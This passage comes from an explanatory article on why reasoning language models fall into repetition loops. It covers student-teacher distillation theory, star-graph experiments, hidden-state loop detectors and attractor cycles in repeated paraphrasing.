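The two Phi-4 models did the opposite. They often found the answer, began to present it and then repeated sentences like "We'll produce answer in plain text" until they ran out of tokens. This happened more often on easy problems because the models reached the answer more often, so the difficulty of the mathematics can't be the cause of this loop.

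### Two attempts that went in circles

One AIME problem pairs the letters A to L at random and writes each pair as a two-letter word with its letters in alphabetical order. The task is to find the probability that the alphabetically last word contains G. Under greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B correctly counted the possible pairings, then repeatedly restated that the letters of each word are in alphabetical order. It broke off, restated the question several times and turned to the pairs that contain G, but then returned to the point about alphabetical order and did not move on. It never reached the helpful observation that, if the last word contains G, no pair can consist of two letters from H to L.

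Pipis and colleagues cut this text off where the final loop began and had both the student and its teacher, QwQ-32B, continue it greedily five times. The student looped every time, while the teacher's five runs produced two distinct continuations, neither of which looped and one of which reached the correct answer. They also sampled 50 continuations from each model and had GPT-5 check them for key insights. At temperature 0.7, GPT-5 found a key insight in 1 of the student's continuations and 34 of the teacher's. At temperature 1, the counts were 8 and 32. Because both models started from the same text, and so from the same state, the loop depended on the student's own next-token rule.

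A second problem is to count the arrangements of the digits 1 to 8 that are divisible by 22. The student correctly worked out that the four digits in odd positions must add up to 18, and so must the four in even positions. It then set the last digit aside but still required the other three even-position digits to add up to 18, which would make the last digit 0. It noted the contradiction, but about five more times it started again from the divisibility rule and made the same mistake.

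The student got out of this loop by making a new mistake. It changed a total that had been correct, which led it to count case by case. In the first case it listed all three sets of digits it needed, but then rechecked a few sums endlessly.

The teacher's continuations of this attempt depended on where it took over. It found the mistake and solved the problem in all five greedy runs from the first contradiction, but got stuck in all five from the start of the final loop, just as the student did. Pipis and colleagues suggest that a confused history may make even a good model continue in a confused way, or that the teacher has learning errors of its own. In attractor terms, the later text lies in the loop's basin for both models, while the earlier text lies outside it for the teacher. Sampling at temperature 1 from the start of the final loop still helped, and GPT-5 judged that 27 of the student's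 50 continuations and 42 of the teacher's 50 made progress.

The repeated contradiction is only loosely a limit cycle, because it ended without any outside disturbance. A search for identical strings can also miss this kind of loop. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* uses a closer definition: it counts failed attempts in which the model keeps resuming from a step it has already rejected. A substantial fraction of failed AIME 2025 attempts did this, under both greedy decoding and top-p sampling.

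### When the useful step is hard to learn

Suppose a teacher model takes a useful step 70 percent of the time and an easy one, such as restating a known fact, 30 percent of the time. With greedy decoding, a student model that copied the teacher perfectly would always take the useful step. Pipis and colleagues explain in Proposition 3.1 how a student that has learned from the teacher's text as well as it can may still always restate the fact.

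The proposition assumes n kinds of situation, all equally common, each with its own useful step. In every situation the training text takes the right useful step with probability 1 − p and the same easy step with probability p. The student cannot tell the situations apart, so it has to use one set of probabilities for all of them: q(0) for the easy step and q(1) to q(n) for the useful ones. Its average training loss is

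loss = −p log q(0) − ((1 − p)/n) × (log q(1) + … + log q(n)).

The probabilities must add up to 1, and the loss is lowest when each one equals its weight in the formula. So q(0) = p, and every useful step gets (1 − p)/n. The easy step keeps its whole probability because it is the same in every situation, while the useful steps have to share theirs. With p = 0.3:

| Steps the student cannot tell apart | Probability of each | Probability of the easy step | Greedy choice |
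|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | the right step |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.30 | one of the two |
| 3 | 0.23 | 0.30 | the easy step |
| 5 | 0.14 | 0.30 | the easy step |

From n = 3 on, the greedy student always chooses the easy step, although it still gives a total probability of 70 percent to doing something useful. If the easy step leads back to where the student was, the student will choose it again.

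Pipis and colleagues call this risk aversion. The name is a little misleading, because the student in the proposition only minimizes its prediction error and does not weigh risks. The bias toward the easy step appears when greedy decoding picks the most probable option.

To see whether real networks behave like this, they trained small ones on a task whose every step they could define exactly. The task uses a star graph, in which a start point leads to a hub with n separate branches, and the end of one branch is the goal. The network reads the start, the goal and a shuffled list of the connections, then has to write out a walk from the start to the goal. Each move in the training walks either goes one step toward the goal, with probability 0.7, or jumps back to the start, with probability 0.3.

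The only hard decision in this task is at the hub, where the network has to work out which branch ends at the goal. Along a branch there is just one way forward, which the network can look up in the list. Bachmann and Nagarajan had found in 2024 that networks trained to predict the next token fail to learn the decision at the hub, so with five branches, each should get a probability of about 0.14. Networks with 85 million parameters did loop under greedy decoding, going from start to hub and back to start. When the researchers shortened the branches, which makes the decision easier to learn, the networks looped only briefly and then reached the goal almost every time.

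In the first version of these experiments, the software failed to make the networks ignore the filler tokens used to make training sequences equally long. Pipis and colleagues published a corrected version with retrained networks in October 2026. The tests on real reasoning models were not affected, and the main conclusions stayed the same, but several details changed. The original networks had seemed to overrate the jump back to the start, giving it a probability above the correct 0.3 on about 91 percent of their visits to the hub. After retraining, the probability stayed close to 0.3. The way probability is shared among the branches is enough to explain the loop without any extra bias.

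### Choosing the same wrong branch again

The repeated contradiction in the divisibility problem doesn't fit this explanation well, because the student kept moving forward and making the same mistake rather than avoiding the next step. To model this case, Pipis and colleagues changed the training walks so that no option at the hub was better than another. Each walk follows a random one of the five branches to its end and returns to the start if the goal isn't there.

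A perfect student would give each branch a probability of 0.2. The trained networks came close, but they slightly favored one or two branches and kept favoring them on later visits. In the original experiments, the top-ranked branch was the same on consecutive visits 98.7 percent of the time, and the second-ranked branch 72.8 percent of the time. A greedy decoder never takes the second-ranked branch, so that branch can't have kept its rank just because the network had read its own earlier choice.

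But with five exactly equal options, even a perfect student would loop under greedy decoding if the decoder always broke ties the same way, so it is a little odd to blame the loop on a learning error here. The decoder has nothing to make the second visit different from the first. If the errors had varied independently from visit to visit, they would have acted like a little randomness and ended the loop.

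The training change that Pipis and colleagues tried creates this difference. On later visits to the hub, the training walk lowers the probability of each branch it has already tried by a fixed margin, 0.05 or 0.1, and divides the removed probability among the untried branches. After one failure with a margin of 0.05, the failed branch has a probability of 0.15 and the other four have 0.2125 each. A greedy decoder that has learned this will try all the branches in turn. The change reduced but did not eliminate looping in the original experiments, but in the corrected version it eliminated looping under greedy decoding.

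A version with ten branches combines both problems. The training walk takes the right branch half the time and otherwise takes one of four particular wrong branches, each with probability 0.125. It never takes the other five. At first the student cannot tell the ten apart. Once the walk has visited a branch and failed, that branch must be one of the four, so the best estimate of its probability is 0.125. The other nine share the remaining 0.875, or about 0.097 each. The branch that has just failed is now the most probable one, so a greedy decoder takes it again.

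This calculation assumes that the student can recognize only the failed branch, but the retrained networks behaved much as it predicts. Under greedy decoding, they visited their most frequent branch 16.89 times on average, whereas a perfect student would have gone straight to the goal. They reached the goal in 15 percent of cases, compared with 79.8 percent at temperature 1.

### How a few looping examples make a loop harder to leave

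In both AIME attempts, the probability the student assigned to its next token rose toward 100 percent once the final loop had begun. The same self-reinforcement occurs in plain text generation. Pipis and colleagues found that very little training data can produce this effect. They replaced 0.1 percent of the training walks with ones that only go back and forth between start and hub. The networks behaved almost as before at the beginning of a walk, but after a few round trips, the probability of another return rose toward 1.

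An ideal predictor would do the same. An ordinary training walk goes from start to hub and straight back with probability 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, while a looping walk always does. If 1 in 1,000 walks is a looping one, Bayes' rule gives a 34 percent chance that the current walk is looping after four such rounds, 71 percent after five and 99.6 percent after eight. As with the web page that repeats a line fifty times, this forecast is sound only if the text came from a source other than the predictor.

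The effect was large at low temperature. At a temperature of 0.2 on the five-branch graph, walks returned from the hub to the start an average of 33.52 times with the added examples, up from 6.16 without them, and the share of walks that reached the goal fell from 19.83 to 9.95 percent. In the version with five equally good branches, a share of 0.1 percent had also seemed enough before the correction, but the retrained networks needed 1 percent. At 1 percent, the average probability of the most visited branch rose from 0.209 at the first visit to 0.797 at the tenth.

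Something similar could happen in real models, because some of the web pages they learn from repeat a line many times. Pipis and colleagues suggest this as one possible source but did not trace it in any model's training data.

### What a higher temperature changes

Temperature makes the decoder take less probable steps more often, but it leaves their order as it was. The five-branch graph is a good place to see what follows from this. A student that gives the return to the start a probability of 0.3 and each branch 0.14 would behave as follows, if its choice depended only on where it is:

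| Temperature | Chance of entering a branch, per visit to the hub | Average visits before it does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 52% | 1.9 |
| 0.2 | 10% | 10 |
| 0 (greedy) | 0% | never |

A moderate temperature ends the loop quickly. (At 0.2, ten visits mean about nine returns to the start. The real networks made only 6.16, probably because their probability of returning drifted down over repeated visits.) But at every temperature, the right branch is only as likely as each of the four wrong ones, so the student leaves the loop sooner and then picks a wrong branch four times out of five.

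Whether a network can recover depends on what else it has learned. In the first set of training walks, each move goes toward the goal or back to the start, never into a wrong branch. Networks trained on these walks saw no examples of abandoning a branch, and on the graph with the longer branches their accuracy stayed near chance however high the temperature. Pipis and colleagues then trained networks on walks that sometimes explore a wrong branch and come back. These networks solved many more cases at higher temperatures. At temperature 1 they needed 67.4 steps on average, while a perfect learner would need 24.6 (108.1 and 24.4 before correction). Under the rules of the walk, a network that could not tell which branch is right would take about 87 steps. The networks trained on the second set did somewhat better, perhaps because they could recognize a branch that had already failed.

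When all five branches were equally good, and the learning errors were therefore small, a high temperature added much less length. Pipis and colleagues conclude that raising the temperature is a reasonable remedy for small errors and a stopgap for large ones. Their results on real models are consistent with this. The OpenThinker3 students almost stopped looping at high temperatures, but their answers were still considerably longer than their teacher's.

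Random sampling can also reduce looping outside mathematics. *When Reasoning Supervision Hurts* (2026) tested reasoning models on writing long reviews of short stories. On 200 stories, Qwen3-8B looped in 14.5 percent of its reviews under greedy decoding and 4.5 percent at temperature 1.

In these tests, Pipis and colleagues kept each model's default top-k and top-p settings. Top-p excludes every other token once the repeated token is probable enough, which makes the loop inescapable. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (Chen and Wang, 2026) shows that a low temperature reduces the learned probability needed for this if the software applies temperature before top-p, as one widely used library does by default. With a top-p threshold of 0.9, a learned probability of 0.823 is enough at a temperature of 0.7. At a temperature of 0.2, the same formula gives about 0.61. Some of the looping at low but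 nonzero temperatures may therefore come from top-p, and the AIME tests can't separate its effect from that of temperature.

Repetition penalties are the obvious alternative, but some of them lower accuracy in mathematics. Chen and Wang tested DRY, a penalty that grows with the length of the passage the model is about to repeat. It lowered accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems by 2.5 to 14.2 percentage points, presumably because a correct solution has to copy long expressions. A penalty based on how often the same continuation has already occurred kept the accuracy of the default settings, and it stopped nearly all endless loops in a separate test on structured text. When Lazaridis and colleagues suppressed self-correction inside one of the Gemma 4 models, the late loops disappeared, but the model began to fail on prompts that had caused no trouble before, so a remedy for loops in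 reasoning has to preserve useful checking.

### From star graphs to real models

The graph experiments show that a network can loop for the reasons Pipis and colleagues give. The evidence that real reasoning models loop for these reasons is weaker. It consists mainly of the pattern across models and problems, plus two attempts by one small model, with another model judging what counted as progress.

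The idea of a step is the hardest part to transfer from the graph, where a step is a single token, to a chain of thought, where it is a stretch of text that the model could word in countless ways. Pipis and colleagues argue that the proposition still applies because training on single tokens also fits the probabilities of longer stretches. That is true, but a restatement can also be worded in many ways, so its probability is divided too. The argument therefore requires the probability of the easy step to stay more concentrated than that of the useful one. This is plausible for a sentence the model has just written and could copy word for word, but less obvious for the first restatement, when there is nothing yet to copy.

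They do have some evidence that limited capacity can make a step hard. In experiments run before the correction, they trained networks of three sizes on the graph with short branches. Under greedy decoding, the 12-layer network went back from hub to start about 5 times, the 2-layer network 11 times and the 1-layer network 72 times. This resembles the pattern within the Qwen and OpenThinker3 families.

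The theory can also explain why reasoning models looped far more than ordinary chat models from the same families. Their training text is full of restating and backtracking, so they have more easy steps that lead back to where they were. The theory fits less well with the Phi-4 models that got stuck while presenting a finished answer, and Pipis and colleagues leave that case open.

Reinforcement learning may not solve the problem either. Pipis and colleagues compare it to training a model on the best of its own attempts, in which a student still imperfectly copies a better teacher. The only direct comparison in their data is between the two Phi-4 models. The one with added reinforcement learning looped in 45 percent of its attempts, and the other looped in 43 percent.

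A stronger test would change how a real model is trained and then count its loops. The margin is an obvious candidate for the change, since developers could select or edit a teacher's text so that the teacher tries something new whenever it returns to an earlier decision. Pipis and colleagues have tried the margin only on star graphs. The plain-language summary of *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* for the ICML machine-learning conference also suggests making the training examples easier for smaller models to learn from.

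## What happens inside a reasoning model before and during a loop

Pipis and colleagues studied looping mainly through the text models write. In *Circular Reasoning* (January 2026), Duan, Pang and colleagues also recorded the network's internal activity before and during a loop, and tried to predict loops from it.

### Number loops and statement loops

LoopBench is a test set designed to provoke loops. GPT-5 wrote its 700 items, 100 for each of seven tasks. Three tasks require long arithmetic, often to hundreds of decimal places: square roots, long division and Newton's method, which finds a root by repeatedly improving a guess. The other four are puzzles about the Tower of Hanoi, truth-tellers and liars, paths through a grid with obstacles, and logicians who deduce hidden numbers. Every prompt includes an instruction to write out each step.

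The loops were either number loops, in which the model repeats a string of digits for more than 500 tokens, or statement loops, in which it repeats one or more sentences. For the rates below, the open models ran at a temperature of 0.6 with a mild repetition penalty, and the commercial models ran at default settings.

| Model | Type | Number loops | Statement loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | open, reasoning | 17.1% | 44.9% |
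| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | open, reasoning | 19.1% | 37.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | open, reasoning | 14.0% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | open, reasoning | 18.9% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | open, reasoning | 22.0% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | open, reasoning | 26.4% | 4.3% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | open, base | 20.6% | 1.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | open, chat | 19.0% | 0.8% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6 | commercial, reasoning | 15.0% | 1.1% |
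| Gemini 2.5 Pro | commercial, reasoning | 5.0% | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | commercial, reasoning | 4.4% | 0.3% |

Number loops occurred in every type of model, including base models, which have only learned to continue text. Statement loops occurred mostly in open reasoning models. Raising the temperature also reduced statement loops much more than number loops. When it rose from 0.1 to 1.0, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's statement loops fell from 61.4 to 3.9 percent, while its number loops fell from 30.6 to 14.9 percent.

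Some number loops may be correct answers. One item asks for the square root of 99,980,001 to 700 decimal places. The root is exactly 9,999, so a complete answer contains 700 zeros, and the 500-token rule counts this as a loop if the model writes one digit per token. Other loops are real failures. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20B worked out 1/193 by long division and correctly found that the remainder returns to 1 after 192 steps, so the digits repeat with a period of 192. But when it wrote out the digits, it got stuck repeating a wrong pattern of about 25 digits.

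All these models came out in 2025 or earlier, but some newer ones still loop. According to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), the 4-billion-parameter reasoning versions of Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 never stopped reasoning on a noticeable share of prompts, so the evaluators had to cut them off after 32,000 tokens. *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026) found that Qwen3.5-4B looped in many of its longest chains of thought, on the tasks where it performed worst. These are small open models, so the results may not apply to the strongest current ones.

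### Does model size matter?

Duan and colleagues found no significant correlation between looping and model size. They concluded that looping comes from how models generate text, not from limited capacity. But Pipis and colleagues found that larger models in the same family looped less.

Both findings can be true. Across the twelve open reasoning models that took LoopBench, the correlation between size and total loop rate is about −0.09, or practically zero. But this figure mixes families with very different training. For example, R1-0528-Qwen3-8B looped on 15 percent of the items, while R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, four times as large, looped on 50 percent. Within the R1-Distill-Qwen and Qwen3 families, statement loops become rarer as size increases. Number loops show no such trend, and in Qwen3 they become more common. Adding the two kinds together hides this difference, since the totals for the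 three Qwen3 models are 29, 27 and 31 percent.

The choice of tasks explains part of the disagreement, because LoopBench contains a lot of long arithmetic and the contest problems do not. Duan and colleagues also ran the 30 problems of AIME 2025, but the three R1-Distill-Qwen models looped on only two, three and two of them, too few to reveal a trend. The definition of a loop matters less. When Pipis and colleagues required 60 copies of a string instead of 20, the looping rates for the R1-Distill-Qwen models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters were 72, 41 and 22 percent, a steeper decline than with 20 copies. The repetition penalty, which only Duan and colleagues used, may also have contributed, but comparing the two studies cannot isolate its effect.

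Other results support the trend within families. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* reports that R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B kept returning to a step it had already rejected in 83 percent of its failed greedy attempts, compared with 52 percent for the 7B model. The Mellum2 evaluators noticed that larger Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models finished their reasoning much more reliably than smaller ones.

Compressing a model tests the role of capacity more directly, because its training and number of weights stay the same. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B looped more often, both before and after reaching an answer, when each weight was stored in 2 bits instead of 16. Coarser weights distort the learned probabilities, so this result fits the view that learning errors cause loops and that larger models loop less because they have fewer of these errors.

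### Stuck on puzzles that have no single answer

Statement loops tend to begin at an impasse, when the model cannot find a solution but does not stop. In one LoopBench puzzle, twelve people make statements about who is lying. Qwen3-32B found two consistent solutions, one with five truth-tellers and one with four. It then reasoned that a puzzle normally has only one solution, so it must have made a mistake. It checked again, found that both solutions were valid, and then repeated the same passage word for word.

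But this puzzle has two solutions. If D is truthful, the truth-tellers are A, D, F, G and I, and if D is lying, they are B, C, G and L. The model had solved the problem and got stuck because it rejected the result.

Other items have no solution. One asks for a path through a four-dimensional grid from (0, 0, 0, 0) to (9, 9, 9, 9), changing one coordinate by 1 with each move and avoiding any point whose coordinates add up to a multiple of 3. The sum starts at 0 and changes by 1 each move, so it must reach 3 on the way to 36. A Tower of Hanoi item that prescribes how often each disk must move is also impossible. LoopBench is therefore a poor measure of how often models loop on well-posed questions, though it does test whether they can recognize an impossible task and stop.

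The task also influences where a loop begins. When models reviewed stories in *When Reasoning Supervision Hurts*, about 96 percent of loops occurred in three criteria that require the model to list things. Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-8B come from different families, but when both looped on the same story, they got stuck at the same criterion 90 percent of the time, compared with the 58 percent expected by chance.

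### From uncertainty to repetition

Duan and colleagues compared 50 looping texts with 50 that did not loop. Words such as "But", "Wait" and "Alternatively" appeared most often shortly before the repetition began, and also received the largest share of the model's attention at that point.

Such words often come where the model is unsure how to continue. Entropy measures this uncertainty:

H = −Σ p(i) log₂ p(i), with the sum running over all possible next tokens.

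Four equally likely tokens give an entropy of 2 bits. If one token has a probability of 99 percent and another has 1 percent, the entropy is 0.08 bits. Once the model started to repeat itself word for word, its entropy fell almost to zero. This may help explain why Mahaut and Franzon measured high confidence from the first round of spontaneous loops in plain text. The model may have been uncertain earlier and become confident only as the loop began.

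The models seemed to start repeating ideas before they repeated wording. Each layer of a model computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. Duan and colleagues averaged the final layer's hidden states over each sentence, sorted the sentences into 200 groups with similar averages, and tracked the order in which the groups appeared. In their examples from R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and Qwen3-8B, the same few groups began to alternate while the sentences were still worded differently.

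It is less clear that the model was repeating the same thought. One group contained the sentences "This seems like a complex problem" and "Wait, but that's not helpful," which are similar in tone but not in content. The method may be detecting a run of remarks that express doubt, which could come before a loop or before a new idea. The chain of thought about alphabetical order that Pipis and colleagues examined is stronger evidence of a repeated thought, because the model restated one fact in different words before it settled on a fixed wording.

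When the text finally repeated, the hidden states did too. Duan and colleagues compared the hidden states for the same token, such as a "But" at the start of a paragraph, in successive rounds of the loop. The cosine similarity between these states, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in exactly the same direction, rose to nearly 1, and the distance between them shrank toward zero.

Duan and colleagues describe the result as a limit cycle. The context keeps growing, so it never returns to an earlier state, but the hidden states from which the model computes its next token become almost periodic. This is partly because the text itself repeats, and nearly identical text generally produces nearly identical hidden states.

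A system on a limit cycle must also return to it after a small disturbance, but Duan and colleagues tested only a large one. After a sentence had repeated three times, they inserted an instruction to conclude and give the answer. The model then finished its chain of thought within 4,000 tokens in 58 to 82 percent of statement loops, depending on the model. They don't report whether the answers were right.

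### How attention sustains the loop

Duan and colleagues attribute the persistence of loops to what they call V-shaped attention, meaning that the models attended mostly to the first few tokens of the text and the most recent ones. Once the last 128 tokens consist of repeats, nearly all the nearby text supports the same continuation. The model adds another copy, which increases its attention to the repeated passage and makes the next copy more likely.

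One might expect the increasing position numbers to disturb this pattern, because every new copy stands further along in the text. Xu and colleagues, who developed *LoopGuard*, explain why they do not. In a widely used method of encoding position, the attention score s(t, i) between tokens at positions t and i depends on their contents and on the distance t − i. If the loop has a period of P tokens, both positions shift by P in the next round and the distance stays the same. So

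s(t, i) ≈ s(t − P, i − P),

and the model distributes its attention within the loop much as it did one round earlier.

Models also show V-shaped attention in ordinary text, so it cannot be what starts a loop. Duan and colleagues observed the attention without changing it, so their results don't show how much it contributes. *LoopGuard* provides better evidence, because deleting the stored data for repeated passages usually broke the loop.

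### An early warning

If hidden states change before the wording repeats, a monitor could raise an alarm early enough to intervene. Duan and colleagues first trained a classifier on hidden states from looping and normal text. It gives each sentence a score x, which is higher when the state looks more like a loop. Classifiers of this kind were right at least 98 percent of the time on statement loops in progress. This has limited practical value because a simple search for repeated sentences can also find these loops.

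Predicting a loop is harder, since single sentences often score high by chance. The monitor therefore adds up the scores using a standard method called the cumulative sum:

S_i = max(0, S_{i−1} + x_i − r).

Here r is the average score of normal text. Sentences that score above r raise the sum and those below it lower the sum, which can't fall below zero. The monitor raises an alarm when S stays above a threshold h for p sentences in a row. Here is an example with made-up scores, r = 0.2, h = 1.5 and p = 3:

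| Sentence | Score x | Sum S | Sentences in a row above 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 0 |
| 7 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 1 |
| 8 | 1.1 | 3.1 | 2 |
| 9 | 1.2 | 4.1 | 3, alarm |

The isolated high score in sentence 2 has no lasting effect, but the steady rise from sentence 5 on triggers the alarm.

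Across eight models, the monitor caught 64 to 76 percent of statement loops before they began, on average 37 to 51 sentences ahead. It also raised false alarms on 24 to 34 percent of normal texts. With p = 1, it caught more loops (72 to 86 percent) but raised false alarms on 40 to 62 percent of normal texts.

These rates come from test sets in which about half the texts looped. Loops are usually rarer in use, so a larger share of the alarms will be false. On LoopBench, about 10 percent of Qwen3-8B's answers contained statement loops. For this model, the monitor caught 64 percent of loops and falsely flagged 30 percent of the texts without loops. At these rates, 1,000 answers would produce 64 correct alarms and 270 false ones, so about one alarm in five would be correct. If 1 percent of answers looped, about one alarm in fifty would be correct.

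This alarm is too unreliable to justify stopping a model, but it could trigger something harmless, such as saving the current state so the model can return to it if a loop follows. Duan and colleagues instead used it to insert the instruction to conclude earlier. This raised the share of finished chains of thought by 2 to 8 percentage points at the 4,000-token limit, or one to four more texts out of 50 per model. They do not report how often the instruction cut off reasoning that was going well.

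The false-alarm rate is also surprisingly high given that the threshold h is above the largest sum observed in normal text. Calibration used 50 normal texts per model, and if new texts were like those 50, only about 1 in 51 should exceed even the largest sum. Perhaps the test texts differed from the calibration texts, or the largest sum was not taken over all 50. In either case, anyone using the monitor would need to recalibrate it on their own tasks.

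### Do models register their own repetition?

In *Word Salad Chopper*, Xie, Zhong and colleagues (2025) make a stronger claim about the same kind of signal, describing reasoning models as "self-aware" when they are trapped in a loop. Their evidence is a simple classifier that uses only the hidden state at each paragraph break. It distinguished looping from normal passages in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with 90 to 94 percent accuracy under greedy decoding and 78 to 94 percent at a temperature of 0.6.

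To train the classifier, they marked a passage as repeated if another model judged it almost identical in meaning to one of the passages shortly before it. They took a run of repeated passages as the start of a loop and labeled everything after it as looping. This is a fair approximation under greedy decoding, where 82 percent of the 7B model's passages after that point on AIME 2025 were repeats. At a temperature of 0.6, only 14 percent were, so most of what the classifier was trained to label as looping at that temperature was not repetition.

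When the classifier detects a loop, Xie and colleagues cut the text back to where the loop began and prompt the model to finish within a fixed number of tokens. On graduate-level science questions, this shortened the 7B model's greedy answers by 54 percent, while accuracy fell from 45.0 to 42.4 percent. Some answers looped again after the cut.

Another of their experiments shows that the classifier also interrupts reasoning that would have succeeded. On a set of school mathematics problems, cutting the text without letting the model continue lowered accuracy from 89.8 to 78.2 percent. A model in an endless loop would have failed anyway, so on at least 11 percent of the problems the classifier must have cut off reasoning that would have led to a correct answer. Letting the model continue after the cut restored nearly all the lost accuracy.

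In *Speculative Probing*, Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov (2026) trained similar classifiers for the newer Qwen3.5 models. These detected repetitive reasoning better than GPT-5.4-mini did when asked to judge the text. Current models therefore also contain information about repetition, but they don't necessarily use it to monitor themselves. A classifier can extract information from a hidden state even if that information doesn't affect what the model writes next.

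It is also unclear whether the signal shows that the model is stuck. Later passages are more likely to carry the looping label, so a classifier might partly detect the length of the text. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that three different measures of looping mostly tracked length. It also found that repetition can be useful. A repetition penalty lowered a fine-tuned model's accuracy by 9.7 percentage points, apparently because the repeated passages were part of its reasoning, while the original model's accuracy barely fell.

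*Qwen-Scope* (2026) reports a more direct test, a search for features, or patterns of internal activity, that became stronger when a model repeated a token. Unexpectedly, the same features were active in both endless and harmless repetition. Strengthening these features made normal text more repetitive, and suppressing them made repetitive text less so.

A control system needs a measurement that leads to a correction. The model appears to have an internal signal for repetition, but at least part of that signal helps to cause more repetition.

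## A model fed its own output, and two models in conversation

Ordinary repetition loops only resemble limit cycles, because their context keeps growing. The resemblance is closer when a program repeatedly gives a model the same instruction to rewrite a text, each time replacing the old version with the new one. The model's input is then only the instruction and the latest version, so if a version appears twice, the whole state has recurred.

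In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had eight models paraphrase 1,000 English sentences 15 times in a row, feeding each paraphrase back in as the next input. Each version tended to resemble the one two steps earlier. For example, GPT-4o-mini wrote that the filibuster in the US Senate "serves as a safeguard to prevent" a majority from dominating the minority. In the next round, it changed this wording to "acts as a protection to stop", and in the round after that it returned almost exactly to the first wording.

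### Scoring a two-step cycle

Wang and colleagues measure the difference d between two texts by edit distance. This is the number of single-character changes that turn one text into the other, scaled so that identical texts get 0 and completely different ones get 1. For a series of versions T(1) to T(M), their 2-periodicity degree is

τ = 1 − [d(T(3), T(1)) + d(T(4), T(2)) + … + d(T(M), T(M−2))] / (M − 2).

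If every version exactly matches the one two steps before it, τ is 1. In English, Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.86, GPT-4o-mini 0.83 and Llama 3 70B 0.60. At 0.60, alternate versions still differ by 40 percent on average, so the cycle is very loose. Wang and colleagues found a particularly strong cycle in the larger Qwen2.5-72B. They also tried other tasks on whole paragraphs. Polishing scored 0.86 and translating back and forth between two languages scored 0.87, compared with 0.80 for paraphrasing.

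But a high score doesn't prove that a text is cycling. Here are two made-up series:

| Version | Alternating | Settling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The dog ran home | The dog ran home |
| 2 | The hound dashed back | The dog raced home |
| 3 | The dog raced home | The dog raced home |
| 4 | The hound dashed back | The dog raced home |
| 5 | The dog raced home | The dog raced home |

Counting changed words instead of characters keeps the arithmetic short. In both series, versions 1 and 3 differ in one word out of four, and the other two pairs are identical, so τ = 1 − 0.25/3, or about 0.92, for both. Only comparing neighboring versions tells the series apart. Neighbors always differ in three words out of four in the alternating series, but soon stop differing in the settling series.

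Wang and colleagues compared every version with every other and confirmed the alternation for paraphrasing. With a prompt that demanded more varied grammar and vocabulary, τ fell to 0.67, so alternate versions differed by 0.33 on average, while a text and its direct paraphrase differed by 0.68.

The translation result is weaker evidence because the procedure alternates between two languages and would produce a period of two with any translator. The score of 0.87 means that translating the text into the other language and back changes it little, so the text is close to a fixed point of the round trip.

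A model asked to improve a text repeatedly can stop changing it. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 improve each of 50 scientific abstracts ten times over. At temperature zero, every abstract reached a version that the model returned unchanged, after 2.6 rounds on average. Four of the 50 still changed in the last round, so the model was not strictly deterministic. At the default temperature the edits also shrank quickly, and the curve that Wu and colleagues fitted to them implies a τ of roughly 0.97 or higher. That is above the score for translation, even though these texts were converging. Gemini 3.5 Flash preferred the final version to the original in all ten cases it judged.

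### Why paraphrases alternate

Wang and colleagues explain the two-step cycle partly by the reversibility of paraphrasing. If B is a paraphrase of A, then A is a paraphrase of B, so the next paraphrase can always return to A. They checked how easily a model could reconstruct each version from the one after it. This was hard at first, but after a few rounds, going back was almost as predictable as going forward.

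Reversibility allows a return but does not force one, since a sentence has many paraphrases and all of them are equally reversible. The model must also favor a few wordings over the rest. Suppose it ranks three wordings A, B and C in that order, and always writes the highest-ranked one that its instructions permit:

| Instruction | Result |
|---|---|
| Improve the text | A, A, A, A… |
| Write something different from the current version | A, B, A, B… |
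| Write something different from the last two versions | A, B, C, A, B, C… |

This rule agrees with the experiments. GPT-5.5 was allowed to leave a good abstract unchanged, and it did. A request for a paraphrase rules out the fixed point, so the next simplest outcome is a two-step cycle. When Wang and colleagues also gave the model the previous version and required the new one to differ from both, the period rose to three. On this account, each step of the cycle is a correct answer to the request. The model hasn't failed at the task, because nobody asked for variety across rounds and it didn't have the earlier rounds anyway.

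Wang and colleagues also attribute the cycle to self-reinforcement, but this can't be the effect seen in plain text generation, because here the context never holds more than one version. The cycle was also partly due to the experiment's design, since at each step the researchers generated ten candidates and kept the most probable one. Picking a candidate at random weakened the cycle, with little loss of meaning.

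The cycle also persisted when the researchers chose randomly among four prompts at each step. It persisted when they passed the text among four different models too, which suggests that these models favor similar wordings. Raising the temperature moved the versions further apart but didn't end the alternation, and at still higher temperatures the text became nonsense.

Changing what the prompt asks for can affect the outcome more than any of this. Tacheny (2025) found in *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models* that the same model could settle, oscillate or wander indefinitely, depending only on the prompt. The outcome also depends on what the rewriting preserves. Paraphrasing keeps the meaning, so texts about different subjects end up in different cycles. Converting an image to a caption and back can lose almost everything. In an experiment that *Mutation Without Variation*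 (2026) summarizes, 700 such runs at seven temperatures all converged on 12 visual motifs.

### How hard is it to push a loop away?

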